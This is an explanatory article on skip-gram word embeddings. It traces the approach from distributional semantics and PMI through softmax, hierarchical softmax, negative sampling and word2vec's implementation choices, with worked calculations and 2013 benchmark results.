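# Skip-gram word embeddings: how predicting context words gives vectors that encode similarity and relations

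## Words as vectors, and the idea that context reveals meaning

Skip-gram turns words into vectors, or lists of numbers, using only a large body of ordinary text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced it at Google in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). The model is trained to predict the words around a given word, and its vectors are adjusted slightly after each prediction to make the next one better. After about a billion words of training, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Some relations between words also correspond to roughly constant differences between vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector close to the one for *queen*.

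Researchers call such a list a word vector, or a word embedding. Each word gets just one, however many meanings it has. (Later language models such as BERT compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word.)

Both ideas behind skip-gram predate its publication in 2013. Linguists argued in the 1950s that a word's contexts reveal its meaning, and by 2003 neural networks were learning word vectors as they learned to predict text.

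### Words as index numbers

The simplest way for a program to store a word is as its position in a vocabulary list. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, *cat* might be number 7,201 and *dog* number 15,332. Neural networks take vectors as input, so the usual practice, called one-hot coding, is to turn each position into a vector of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else.

The numbers are arbitrary, so the coding makes all words equally different from one another. *Cat* is no closer to *dog* than it is to *Tuesday*. Mikolov and colleagues describe this as treating words as "atomic units". They note that the approach is simple and robust, and that simple models trained on huge amounts of text had often beaten complex models trained on less.

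Representing words as index numbers makes it hard for a program to handle sentences it has never seen, and most sentences are new to it. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a program trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", which should treat "A dog was running in a room" as almost as likely. Index numbers don't encode the similarity between *cat* and *dog* or *bedroom* and *room*, and the two sentences share only the word *in*. More text alone won't fix this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 sequences of ten words, and any library contains only a tiny fraction of them.

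The alternative is a dense vector, which is short (50 to 1,000 numbers instead of 50,000) and has mostly nonzero entries. *Cat* and *dog* can then have nearly the same numbers, so what a program learns about one can carry over to the other.

### Measuring similarity: dot product and cosine

"Nearly the same numbers" needs a definition. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (6, 8):

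u · v = 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50

The dot product is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions, so it roughly measures similarity. But it favours long vectors. The dot product of u with itself is only 25, so by this measure u is more similar to v than to itself. This is a problem for words, because frequent words have long vectors in a table of word counts.

The cure is to divide by the two lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so u has length √25 = 5 and v has length √100 = 10. The result of the division is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

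cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|) = 50 / (5 × 10) = 1

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The vector (4, 3) points in a slightly different direction from u, and their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to u, so their cosine is 0. The vector (−3, −4) points the opposite way from u, so their cosine is −1. Any two different one-hot vectors have a cosine of 0, because their 1s are never in the same position.

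### The distributional hypothesis

The numbers in a word's vector can come from human ratings. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues placed words on three scales of feeling (pleasantness, intensity and degree of control), which made each word a point in three dimensions. On such scales *heartbreak* is at about (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). This works, but people have to rate every word, and three scales of feeling leave out most of what a word means.

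The other source is text. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the field's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with the word *ongchoi*. Suppose a reader who doesn't know the word sees three snippets: "Ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic", "Ongchoi is superb over rice", and "ongchoi leaves with salty sauces". The reader has seen *garlic*, *rice*, *leaves* and *salty* used around spinach, chard and collard greens, and can infer that ongchoi is probably a leafy green without being given a definition or shown the plant. The inference is correct, and the plant's English name is water spinach.

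This guess rests on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The American linguist Zellig Harris set it out in 1954, observing that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost entirely the same contexts, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some. He proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference between their contexts, which suggests a way to measure differences in meaning. In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth expressed the same idea as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps".

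In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) went back to the original writings of Harris and Firth and found that their theories differ a good deal, although papers on word vectors routinely cite them together as if they held one theory. Harris wanted linguistics to study only the forms of language, without appealing to psychology or the speakers' situation. Firth came to linguistics through anthropology, and the company he had in mind included the people and objects present when somebody speaks. A program that reads text and looks at neighbouring words therefore follows Harris, and takes little from Firth beyond the slogan and his interest in words that habitually occur together.

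The software infers meaning from context, which reverses the claim that similar meanings produce similar contexts. Harris knew that this reverse inference could fail. His example, quoted by Brunila and LaViolette, is a sentence about having bumped into a pole, which could describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland.

### Counting, and correcting the counts

Turning the hypothesis into a procedure takes very little. Choose a window, say four words on either side. Go through a corpus (a body of text) and, for every word, tally the words that fall inside its window. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia for four words and five of their possible context words:

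| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row of this co-occurrence table is already a word vector. Computed from only the columns for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, the cosine between *information* and *digital* is 0.996, and between *information* and *cherry* it is 0.018.

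Raw counts are still a crude measure. Words like *the* and *it* occur next to almost everything, so their high counts carry almost no information about any particular word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead measures how much more often two words occur together than their frequencies alone would predict. Church and Hanks (1990) introduced it to language processing in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*.

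Take an invented corpus with 1,000,000 word-context pairs. *Coffee* is the centre word in 1,000 of them, *cup* is the context word in 2,000, and the two occur together in 100:

| | context *cup* | any other context | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *coffee* | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| any other word | 1,900 | 997,100 | 999,000 |
| total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Cup* makes up 0.2% of all contexts. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, *cup* would also make up about 0.2% of the contexts of *coffee*, which is 2 pairs out of 1,000. The actual number is 100, or fifty times as many. PMI is the logarithm of that ratio:

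PMI = ln [(100 × 1,000,000) / (1,000 × 2,000)] = ln 50 = 3.91

A PMI of 0 means that the words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative one means less often. (Some authors use logarithms to base 2, which would give 5.64 here. Only the scale changes.)

This correction can reverse a ranking based on raw counts. If the Wikipedia table above were the whole corpus, *information* and *data*, which co-occur 3,982 times, would have a PMI of only 0.09 in base 2, while *cherry* and *pie*, which co-occur 442 times, would have a PMI of 4.38. PMI also matters for skip-gram, because its training approximates a table of PMI values.

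PMI overrates rare words because their counts are small. Two words that each occur once in the invented corpus, and occur together, get a PMI of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8. That is more than three times the value for *coffee* and *cup*, based on a single sentence. A common remedy is to raise the context counts to the power 0.75 before computing the probabilities, which slightly increases the estimated probability of rare contexts and so lowers their PMI.

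A worse problem is that most pairs of words in the table never occur together. Their count is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) used 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives a table of about 36 billion cells. With a window of two words on either side, the corpus yields at most 6 billion pairs, so at least five cells in six would be empty even if no pair ever repeated. An empty cell is also poor evidence that two words tend not to occur together. If each word has a probability of one in a million, we would expect them to occur together by chance only once in a trillion pairs, so they would probably be missing from a corpus of billions of pairs even if they were unrelated.

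Adding a small fake count to every cell removes the infinities but leaves 36 billion non-zero numbers to store. Another option is to set the unseen pairs to 0 and keep everything else, but then a pair that occurs once when chance predicts dozens gets a negative value, which wrongly ranks it below a pair that never occurs.

The usual answer is positive PMI, or PPMI, which sets every negative value, including negative infinity, to 0. Levy and Goldberg's intuition for why this does little harm is that people easily think of things that go with Canada, such as snow, but find it much harder to think of things that don't, such as desert. They also admit an exception, which is that PPMI discards verbs' strong shared tendency *not* to follow words like *the*, though this helps to mark them as verbs.

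### Two routes to short vectors

A row of a PPMI table is a decent word vector, but it has as many entries as the vocabulary has words, and nearly all of them are 0. *Car* and *automobile* are also separate columns, so if one word often occurs near *car* and another often occurs near *automobile*, their vectors don't reflect that resemblance. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) report in the newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that short dense vectors do better than long sparse ones in every language-processing task, and say that nobody completely understands why. Missed synonyms may be part of the reason. Another part may be that a program reading 300 numbers per word has far fewer weights to learn than one reading 50,000.

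One way to get short vectors is to build the big table first and then compress it. Singular value decomposition, a linear algebra method, splits the table into separate patterns and ranks them by strength. Keeping only the strongest few hundred gives the closest copy of the table possible with that many patterns, measured by squared error. The Wikipedia counts show why this can work. The rows for *cherry* and *strawberry* have roughly one shape, and those for *digital* and *information* have another, so two numbers per word (how much fruit, how much computing) reproduce most of the five-column table.

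Scott Deerwester and colleagues applied the technique to a word-by-document table around 1990 and called the result latent semantic analysis. It typically kept 300 numbers per word. Hinrich Schütze soon did the same with a word-by-word table, keeping 97 numbers per word.

The other way is to learn the vectors by training a language model, without building a table. A language model is a program that estimates the probability of the next word given the words before it. Until the 2000s, the successful ones mostly relied on counts of short word sequences, but Bengio and colleagues used a neural network. Every word in the vocabulary gets a vector of 30 to 100 numbers, random at first. To predict a word, the network looks up the vectors of the few words before it, joins them end to end, passes them through a layer of non-linear units, and produces a probability for each word in the vocabulary.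 Training adjusts the vectors and the rest of the network to make the actual next word more probable. Because *cat* and *dog* precede and follow much the same words, giving them similar vectors improves the predictions, and training on a sentence about a cat then also raises the probability of a similar sentence about a dog.

The network, combined with a simple counting model, predicted words better than the best of the counting models. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of mixed English, the best counting model's perplexity was 24% higher. (Perplexity is, loosely, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) On 14 million words of news text, it was about 8% higher. Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing the learned vectors with ready-made ones from a compressed co-occurrence table. They report in a single sentence, without figures, that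 this failed.

The vectors were still a by-product, but Collobert and Weston (2008) came closer to making them a goal in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*. They took windows of text from Wikipedia, made a fake copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one, and trained a network to score the real window above the fake. The task is useful only because it makes the network learn which words belong where, using the words both before and after the middle position. Words with related meanings ended up with vectors close together.

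Slow training held this work back. To compute the probability of the next word, the network of Bengio and colleagues had to score every word in the vocabulary, 17,964 of them in the news experiment, and then divide by the total. This took about 10 million operations for each word of training text, 99.7% of them in the output layer. Five passes through 14 million words took about three weeks on 40 processors. Bengio and Senecal (2003), in *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling*, proposed running the network on only the correct word and a few randomly drawn wrong ones. Collobert and Weston's task needs only two scores at a time.

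For a vocabulary of a million words, arranging the words as a tree cuts the work in the output layer from a million steps to about twenty. The non-linear layer in the middle then becomes the bottleneck. By Mikolov and colleagues' figures for typical networks, it requires between 250,000 and 2 million multiplications for each training word. A related recurrent network that they used for comparison took about eight weeks on a single processor to process 320 million words. As far as they knew, nobody had trained any of the earlier designs on more than a few hundred million words, and then only with vectors of 50 to 100 numbers.

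So they removed the non-linear layer. They accepted that the simpler network might represent the data less precisely, and bet that training on far more text would make up for it.

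## How skip-gram is trained

Training starts by turning running text into pairs of words. A program goes through the corpus one word at a time, takes the current word as the centre, and pairs it with each word in the window around it. With a window of two words on either side, the sentence "the cat drank warm milk today" gives four pairs for the centre word *drank*: (*drank*, *the*), (*drank*, *cat*), (*drank*, *warm*) and (*drank*, *milk*). The whole sentence gives 18 pairs, because words near the ends have fewer neighbours. Each pair is one training example, in which the model receives the first word and predicts the second.

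The training pairs don't include the words' positions. *Cat* comes just before *drank* and *milk* comes two places after it, but the model makes the same prediction for every position in the window. Even a perfectly trained skip-gram model would therefore be bad at guessing the word in a particular position. This hardly matters, because the predictions are only used to learn the vectors.

### Two vectors for every word

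The model consists of two tables of numbers, each with one row for every word in the vocabulary. A word's row in the first table is its input vector, which the model uses when the word is the centre, and its row in the second is its output vector, which the model uses when the word is a possible context word. Both tables start with arbitrary values. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) used a vocabulary of 692,000 words and vectors of 300 numbers, so each table held about 208 million numbers.

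Descriptions of skip-gram as a neural network start with a one-hot vector for the centre word, which the network multiplies by the input table. Rong (2014) points out in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* that this multiplication only copies one row. For example, if a vocabulary has three words with input vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3), multiplying the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) by this table gives (0.5, 0.1), the second row. A program can look up the row instead of multiplying.

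The copied row is the hidden layer. Most neural networks apply a non-linear function to each hidden unit's total, but skip-gram leaves it unchanged. The model then takes the dot product of the centre word's input vector with every output vector, which gives one score for each word in the vocabulary. A higher score means a higher predicted probability that the word appears near the centre word.

Skip-gram gives each word an input vector and an output vector, but the papers on these models don't explain why. Goldberg and Levy (2014) suggest a reason in *word2vec Explained*. Words rarely occur close to themselves, so *dog* should get a low score as a context of *dog*. With only one vector per word, that score would be the dot product of the vector with itself, which is its squared length and can never be negative. After training, users normally keep the input vectors and discard the output vectors.

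### The objective, and why it is expensive

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If v is the input vector of the centre word and u is the output vector of a context word, then

p(context | centre) = exp(u · v) / Σ exp(u′ · v)

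where the sum runs over the output vectors u′ of all the words in the vocabulary.

Training tries to make the probabilities of the words that really occur in the text as high as possible. For a corpus of T words and a window of C words on either side, the quantity to maximise is the average log probability:

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ ln p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), with j running from −C to C and skipping 0

Here wₜ is the word at position t. The logarithm turns a product of many tiny probabilities into a sum. It also heavily penalizes the model for giving an actual context word a very low probability. A context word with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds −6.9.

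The program improves the vectors by gradient ascent. After each example, it works out in which direction a small change to the vectors would raise the objective fastest, and moves them a little that way. Zhang, Liu and Biś (2019), in *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model*, write out the resulting rule. For one pair, the change to the centre word's input vector is

change in v = η × (u − Σ p(u′) u′)

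where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step, and p(u′) is the probability that the model gave to the word with output vector u′. The centre vector moves towards the output vector of the word that did occur and away from the output vectors of all the other words, most strongly from those that the model wrongly thought likely. When the model already gives the right word a probability near 1, almost nothing moves.

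Both the probability and the update need a sum over the whole vocabulary, which Mikolov and colleagues put at 100,000 to 10 million words. With their 692,000 words and 300 numbers per vector, computing the scores for a single pair takes about 208 million multiplications. Computing the scores for a billion words of text, with six pairs per word, would take about 1.2 × 10^18 multiplications, which is about four years' work for a processor that does ten billion a second. The program would also have to adjust all 692,000 output vectors after every pair.

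### Hierarchical softmax

One way round this is to replace the flat list of words with a binary tree, an idea that Frederic Morin and Yoshua Bengio brought to neural language models in 2005. Each word sits at the end of a branch, and each fork has a vector of its own. At a fork with vector a, the probability of going left is σ(a · v), where σ is the logistic function

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for a score of 0, about 0.98 for 4 and about 0.02 for −4. The probability of going right is 1 − σ(a · v), which equals σ(−a · v).

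The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. If the path goes left, left and then right at forks with vectors a, b and d, the word's probability is σ(a · v) × σ(b · v) × σ(−d · v). The two probabilities at every fork add up to 1, so the probabilities of all the words do too, and no sum over the vocabulary is needed to normalize them. With a vocabulary of 692,000 words, finding one word's probability means evaluating about 19 forks instead of computing 692,000 scores.

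Mikolov and colleagues used a Huffman tree, which gives frequent words shorter paths than rare ones. They estimate that this makes scoring about twice as fast as with a balanced tree for a vocabulary of a million words. They also warn that the shape of the tree considerably affects the results. A Huffman tree arranges words by frequency, so words on the same branch may have nothing else in common.

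### Negative sampling

Negative sampling replaces the prediction task with a yes-or-no task. The program takes a real pair from the text, such as (*drank*, *milk*), and makes a few false pairs, such as (*drank*, *treaty*) and (*drank*, *seven*), by keeping the centre word and drawing k random words, called negatives, from the vocabulary. The model then has to tell the real pair from the false ones.

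The model's estimate that a pair is real is the logistic function of its score. Let v be the input vector of the centre word, u the output vector of the true context word, and n₁ to nₖ the output vectors of the negatives. For one real pair, training maximises

ln σ(u · v) + ln σ(−n₁ · v) + … + ln σ(−nₖ · v)

The first term grows as the real pair's score rises, and each of the other terms grows as a false pair's score falls.

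The false pairs are essential. Goldberg and Levy show that with only real pairs, the task can be solved perfectly by making all the vectors identical and long enough for every dot product to be about 40. The model would then give every pair a probability near 1 of being real, and the vectors would carry no information about words.

Some of the false pairs will be real by accident, because a randomly drawn word may also occur near the centre word. This often happens with *the*. The program still counts these pairs as false, so training sometimes raises a pair's score and sometimes lowers it. The score settles where the two effects balance, at a level that depends on how much more often the pair occurs than it would by chance.

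The gradient takes two facts from calculus. The slope of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the slope of ln σ(−x) is −σ(x). This gives three update rules:

change in v = η × [(1 − σ(u · v)) u − σ(n₁ · v) n₁ − … − σ(nₖ · v) nₖ]

change in u = η × (1 − σ(u · v)) v

change in nᵢ = −η × σ(nᵢ · v) v

The factors 1 − σ(u · v) and σ(nᵢ · v) are the model's errors, because the model should output 1 for the real pair and 0 for a false one. With five negatives, each update changes only seven of the 1.4 million vectors in the two tables.

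### One update by hand

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, there is one negative sample, and the learning rate is 0.1. The centre word has the input vector v = (0.5, 0.1), the true context word has the output vector u = (0.2, 0.4), and the negative sample has the output vector n = (0.3, −0.2).

The scores are

u · v = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.140

n · v = 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.130

so the model rates the two pairs almost alike. The logistic function gives σ(0.140) = 0.535 and σ(0.130) = 0.532. The error on the real pair is 1 − 0.535 = 0.465, and the error on the false pair is 0.532.

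The centre vector moves towards u in proportion to the first error and away from n in proportion to the second:

change in v = 0.1 × [0.465 × (0.2, 0.4) − 0.532 × (0.3, −0.2)] = (−0.007, 0.029)

The new centre vector is about (0.493, 0.129). Its score with the true context word has risen from 0.140 to 0.150, and its score with the negative word has fallen from 0.130 to 0.122. Most of the vector's change is in its second component, where the output vectors u and n have opposite signs. The first components of u and n are both positive, so the movement toward u and the movement away from n nearly cancel out there.

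The output vectors move too, and their updates use the old value of v:

new u = (0.2, 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.465 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.223, 0.405)

new n = (0.3, −0.2) − 0.1 × 0.532 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.273, −0.205)

After all three vectors are updated, the real pair scores 0.162 and the false pair scores 0.108, so the gap between them has grown from 0.010 to 0.054. The objective for this example has risen only from −1.386 to −1.364. The model still gives the false pair a 53% chance of being real, and it takes billions of such steps to produce useful vectors.

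The update of v moves the centre vector toward the vector of the observed context word and away from that of the sampled one. Zhang and colleagues observe that negative sampling draws random context words for a given centre word but never random centre words for a given context word, although the input and output vectors have equivalent roles in the softmax objective.

### The link to noise-contrastive estimation

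Negative sampling is a simplified form of noise-contrastive estimation, a method that Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2010. It also trains a model to tell real data from random noise, but it is a way of fitting a probability model without computing the sum in the denominator. Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, sets the two side by side. Write s for exp(u · v) and q for the probability of drawing the context word as noise. The estimated probability that a pair is real is

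noise-contrastive estimation: s / (s + kq)

negative sampling: s / (s + 1)

The term kq corrects for how often the noise produces a word. A pair with a very common word is weak evidence because the noise often produces that word too. With this correction, the method approaches the softmax solution as the number of noise words grows. Negative sampling drops the correction, so the two methods agree only when kq is 1 for every word. This requires drawing all words with equal probability and using as many negatives as there are words in the vocabulary. Dyer concludes that negative sampling works for learning word vectors but not for fitting a language model.

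Mikolov and colleagues knew that negative sampling changes the objective, but they wanted good vectors and didn't need accurate probabilities. Negative sampling is also simpler than noise-contrastive estimation because it needs only the random words, not the probability of drawing each one. *Statistical embedding* (2021), a review written for statisticians, calls skip-gram with negative sampling "a slightly heuristic method", partly because of this sudden change of objective.

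*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares two versions of noise-contrastive estimation, one that classifies each word as real or noise and one that ranks the real word against the noise words. The ranking version recovers the right parameters under weaker assumptions. Negative sampling comes from the classifying version. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that negative sampling is proper noise-contrastive estimation, but of a different model from the softmax. It fits the ratio between how often a word pair occurs and how often the noise would produce it, whereas the softmax describes the probability of a context word given a centre word. Negative sampling also fixes at zero a constant that the full method would learn. SigLIP, a later model that matches images with captions, uses the same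 loss but learns the constant. These findings are compatible with Dyer's result, which concerns only whether negative sampling recovers the softmax.

### Choices in the released software

The objective leaves many choices open, and the ones made in the word2vec software affect the vectors. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) note in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that some of the papers don't mention certain choices, though anyone who runs the standard code uses them.

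The window size that a user sets is only a maximum. For each centre word, the software draws the actual size at random from the whole numbers between 1 and that maximum. With a maximum of 5, the window always includes the adjacent words and includes a word five places away one time in five. On average, this is equivalent to weighting the five distances by 5/5, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which makes sense because nearer words are usually more closely related to the centre word. It is also faster than applying the weights directly, because each centre word has an average of six pairs instead of ten.

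Another choice thins out very common words. The pair (*France*, *Paris*) is informative, while (*France*, *the*) is nearly worthless. Mikolov and colleagues therefore discard each occurrence of a word with the probability

P(discard) = 1 − √(t / f)

where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a threshold, typically about 0.00001. The program never discards words rarer than the threshold. If *the* makes up 5% of the text, the formula discards 98.6% of its occurrences. A word that makes up 0.01% loses 68%. *The* was 500 times as common as that word before the thinning and is about 22 times as common after it, so the order of the frequencies survives but the gaps shrink. Mikolov and colleagues chose the formula because it thins out frequent words aggressively and still keeps their order. They call the choice heuristic and report that it worked well in practice.

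The released code uses a different formula, keeping each occurrence of a word with probability √(t/f) + t/f (McCormick, 2017). Its default threshold t is 0.001, a hundred times higher than the paper's. With these settings, the code keeps about 16% of the occurrences of *the*, against 1.4% under the paper's settings, and keeps every occurrence of any word that makes up less than about 0.26% of the text. The text left after subsampling may therefore be quite different depending on which formula and threshold were used.

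Subsampling discards words before the software forms the pairs, which widens the effective window. If "the cat drank the milk from a bowl" loses *the*, *from* and *a*, it becomes "cat drank milk bowl", and *drank* and *bowl* are two places apart instead of five. Goldberg and Levy suggest that this widening is part of why subsampling helps, because the extra words it lets in are mostly informative. Levy and colleagues later tried removing the same words without widening the window and found that the scores were comparable. If so, the widening can't be the main benefit. The software also deletes the rarest words before it forms the pairs (in the 2013 experiments, those with fewer than five occurrences), but preliminary tests by Levy and colleagues showed that this had only a small effect.

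The program draws each word as a negative with probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4. This is a compromise between drawing words as often as they occur and drawing them all equally often. A word that makes up 5% of the text is 50,000 times as common as one that occurs once in a million words, but the program draws it only about 3,300 times as often. Rare words therefore serve as negatives more often than their frequency would suggest, which lowers their scores a little. Mikolov and colleagues tried all three options and report that the power 3/4 clearly did best on every task. They give no theoretical reason for it, and *Statistical embedding* also calls the exponent heuristic. Counting methods now apply the same correction to PMI, after Levy and colleagues borrowed it from word2vec.

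Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 negatives per real pair for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. Levy and colleagues distinguish two effects of using more negatives. It gives a better sample of the noise, and it lowers the proportion of real pairs, from one in two with a single negative to one in sixteen with fifteen. The lower proportion reduces the scores of all pairs, so the model is less likely to classify any pair as real.

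The learning rate falls during training. In the first of their two 2013 papers, Mikolov and colleagues started it at 0.025, a quarter of the rate in the worked example, and lowered it linearly to nearly zero by the end of training. Each update is noisy because it depends on one pair and a few random words. Large early steps move the vectors away from their arbitrary starting values, and small late steps let the noise average out. Mikolov and colleagues also got slightly better vectors from one pass through 1.6 billion words, which took two days, than from three passes through 783 million words, which took three days.

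Training is not guaranteed to find the best possible vectors, because skip-gram learns both tables at once. Goldberg and Levy note that if either table were fixed, learning the other would be logistic regression, a standard problem in which gradient steps lead to the best solution.

### Phrases as single tokens

*Boston Globe* is a newspaper, and no combination of the vectors for *Boston* and *globe* is likely to reveal that. Mikolov and colleagues deal with this before training, by finding word pairs that occur together unusually often and joining each into one token, which then gets its own vectors like any other word. The score for two adjacent words a and b is

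score = (count(a b) − δ) / (count(a) × count(b))

and the program joins pairs whose score exceeds a threshold. Without δ, this would be the ratio inside the logarithm of PMI divided by the size of the corpus, and it would have the same weakness for rare words. Two words that each occur once, side by side, would get a score of 1, the highest possible. Subtracting a δ of, say, 5 makes that score negative and hardly affects a pair that occurs thousands of times. "New York Times" becomes a token under this rule, while "this is" stays as two words, because both of its words are common everywhere. Two to four passes with a falling threshold build up longer phrases, since a joined pair can itself join with a neighbour.

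### What the choices were worth in 2013

Mikolov and colleagues compared the training methods on one billion words of internal Google news data, with vectors of 300 numbers. They used each set of vectors to answer analogy questions and measured the percentage they got right. Syntactic questions are about word forms (*quick* is to *quickly* as *slow* is to what?), and semantic ones are mostly about facts such as capital cities.

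| Method | Subsampling | Minutes | Syntactic % | Semantic % | Total % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sampling, 5 negatives | none | 38 | 63 | 54 | 59 |
| Negative sampling, 15 negatives | none | 97 | 63 | 58 | 61 |
| Hierarchical softmax | none | 41 | 53 | 40 | 47 |
| Noise-contrastive estimation, 5 noise words | none | 38 | 60 | 45 | 53 |
| Negative sampling, 5 negatives | t = 0.00001 | 14 | 61 | 58 | 60 |
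| Negative sampling, 15 negatives | t = 0.00001 | 36 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Hierarchical softmax | t = 0.00001 | 21 | 52 | 59 | 55 |

Negative sampling scored six points higher than noise-contrastive estimation with the same training time, so dropping the correction for the noise distribution did no harm here. Tripling the number of negative samples made training take about two and a half times as long and raised the score by one or two points.

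Subsampling cut the training time by about half for hierarchical softmax and by nearly two thirds for negative sampling. Mikolov and colleagues also write that it makes the vectors "significantly more accurate", but their table supports this only for hierarchical softmax, where total accuracy rose from 47% to 55%. For negative sampling, total accuracy rose by at most one point, because accuracy rose by three or four points on the semantic questions but fell by two on the syntactic ones. The table gives one result for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

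On a separate set of analogy questions about phrases, such as newspapers and the cities they belong to, subsampling mattered far more and changed the ranking of the training methods. With the same news text, it raised the accuracy of negative sampling with 15 negatives from 27% to 42%, and that of hierarchical softmax from 19%, the worst result, to 47%, the best. Mikolov and colleagues then trained a model with hierarchical softmax, 1,000 numbers per vector and whole sentences as windows. It reached 66% when trained on 6 billion words and 72% on about 33 billion. The results on the two sets of questions support their conclusion that the best training method depends on the task.

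### CBOW, the sister model

The word2vec software also trains CBOW, the continuous bag-of-words model, which reverses the task. It averages the input vectors of all the words in the window and uses the average to predict the centre word. It is faster than skip-gram because it makes one prediction per centre word instead of one per pair. In the first 2013 paper, three passes through 783 million words on one processor took about one day for CBOW and three for skip-gram, but CBOW answered only 36% of the analogy questions correctly and skip-gram 53%. Nearly all of the gap was in the semantic questions. Other researchers also found CBOW weaker. In *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, İrsoy and Benton (2020) traced this to a bug in several popular programs, including word2vec, which computed the CBOW update wrongly when using negative sampling. With the bug corrected, CBOW matched skip-gram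 while training many times faster. The first 2013 comparison used hierarchical softmax, though, so this bug may not explain that gap. Dai and Du describe CBOW as the simplest case of the task on which Google trained BERT, which is to fill in hidden words from the words around them, with a plain average where BERT has a deep network.

### Why billions of words became affordable

In the first paper, Mikolov and colleagues measure the computation needed for training as E × T × Q, where E is the number of passes through the text, T is the number of words in it, and Q is the number of parameters the program uses for each word. The formulas for Q show how much computation removing the non-linear layer saves. In the table, N is the number of input words, D the length of the vectors, H the number of units in the non-linear layer, V the size of the vocabulary and C the maximum window. All four models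 use a tree for the output, which gives the log₂ V term. The example takes N = 10 (8 for CBOW), D = 100, H = 500, C = 10 and a vocabulary of a million words.

| Model | Q | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, as in Bengio and colleagues | N × D + N × D × H + H × log₂ V | 511,000 |
| Recurrent network | H × H + H × log₂ V | 260,000 |
| Skip-gram | C × (D + D × log₂ V) | 21,000 |
| CBOW | N × D + D × log₂ V | 2,800 |

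The term N × D × H, for the connections between the input vectors and the non-linear layer, accounts for 500,000 of the feedforward network's 511,000. Skip-gram has no such term, but without the tree it would still have to score a million words for every pair. Negative sampling reduces the computation further. With five negatives, the model scores 6 words per pair instead of passing about 20 forks in the tree, which reduces the example's total to 7,000, and the total no longer depends on vocabulary size.

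Skip-gram also took less computing time in practice, as the formulas predict. On Google's distributed system, a feedforward network with vectors of 100 numbers took 14 days on about 180 processor cores to train on 6 billion words. Skip-gram with vectors of 1,000 numbers took two and a half days on about 125 cores, which is about an eighth of the computing time, even though its vectors were ten times as long. The core counts are estimates because other jobs shared the machines. Mikolov and colleagues didn't train the feedforward network with vectors of 1,000 numbers because it would have taken too long.

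The later single-machine program was even faster. Its makers report training on more than 100 billion words a day, which is consistent with the 14 minutes per billion words of the fastest setting in their comparison. Levy and colleagues, working at a university, needed about half a day for 10.5 billion words. Collobert's earlier 50-dimensional vectors had taken two months to train.

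## Why words with similar contexts get similar vectors

Skip-gram's objective contains only dot products between an input vector and an output vector, never between two input vectors, so it doesn't directly require *cat* and *dog* to end up close together. After deriving negative sampling in 2014, Goldberg and Levy asked why it produces good vectors and answered, "We don't really know." Their intuition was that words with many contexts in common become similar, but they called this "very hand-wavy".

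Mathematical analysis has since made much of this intuition precise. Unlike an experiment, a proof applies to every corpus that meets its assumptions. But most of the proofs cover either a simplified model or an optimum that training never reaches.

### A separate regression for each word

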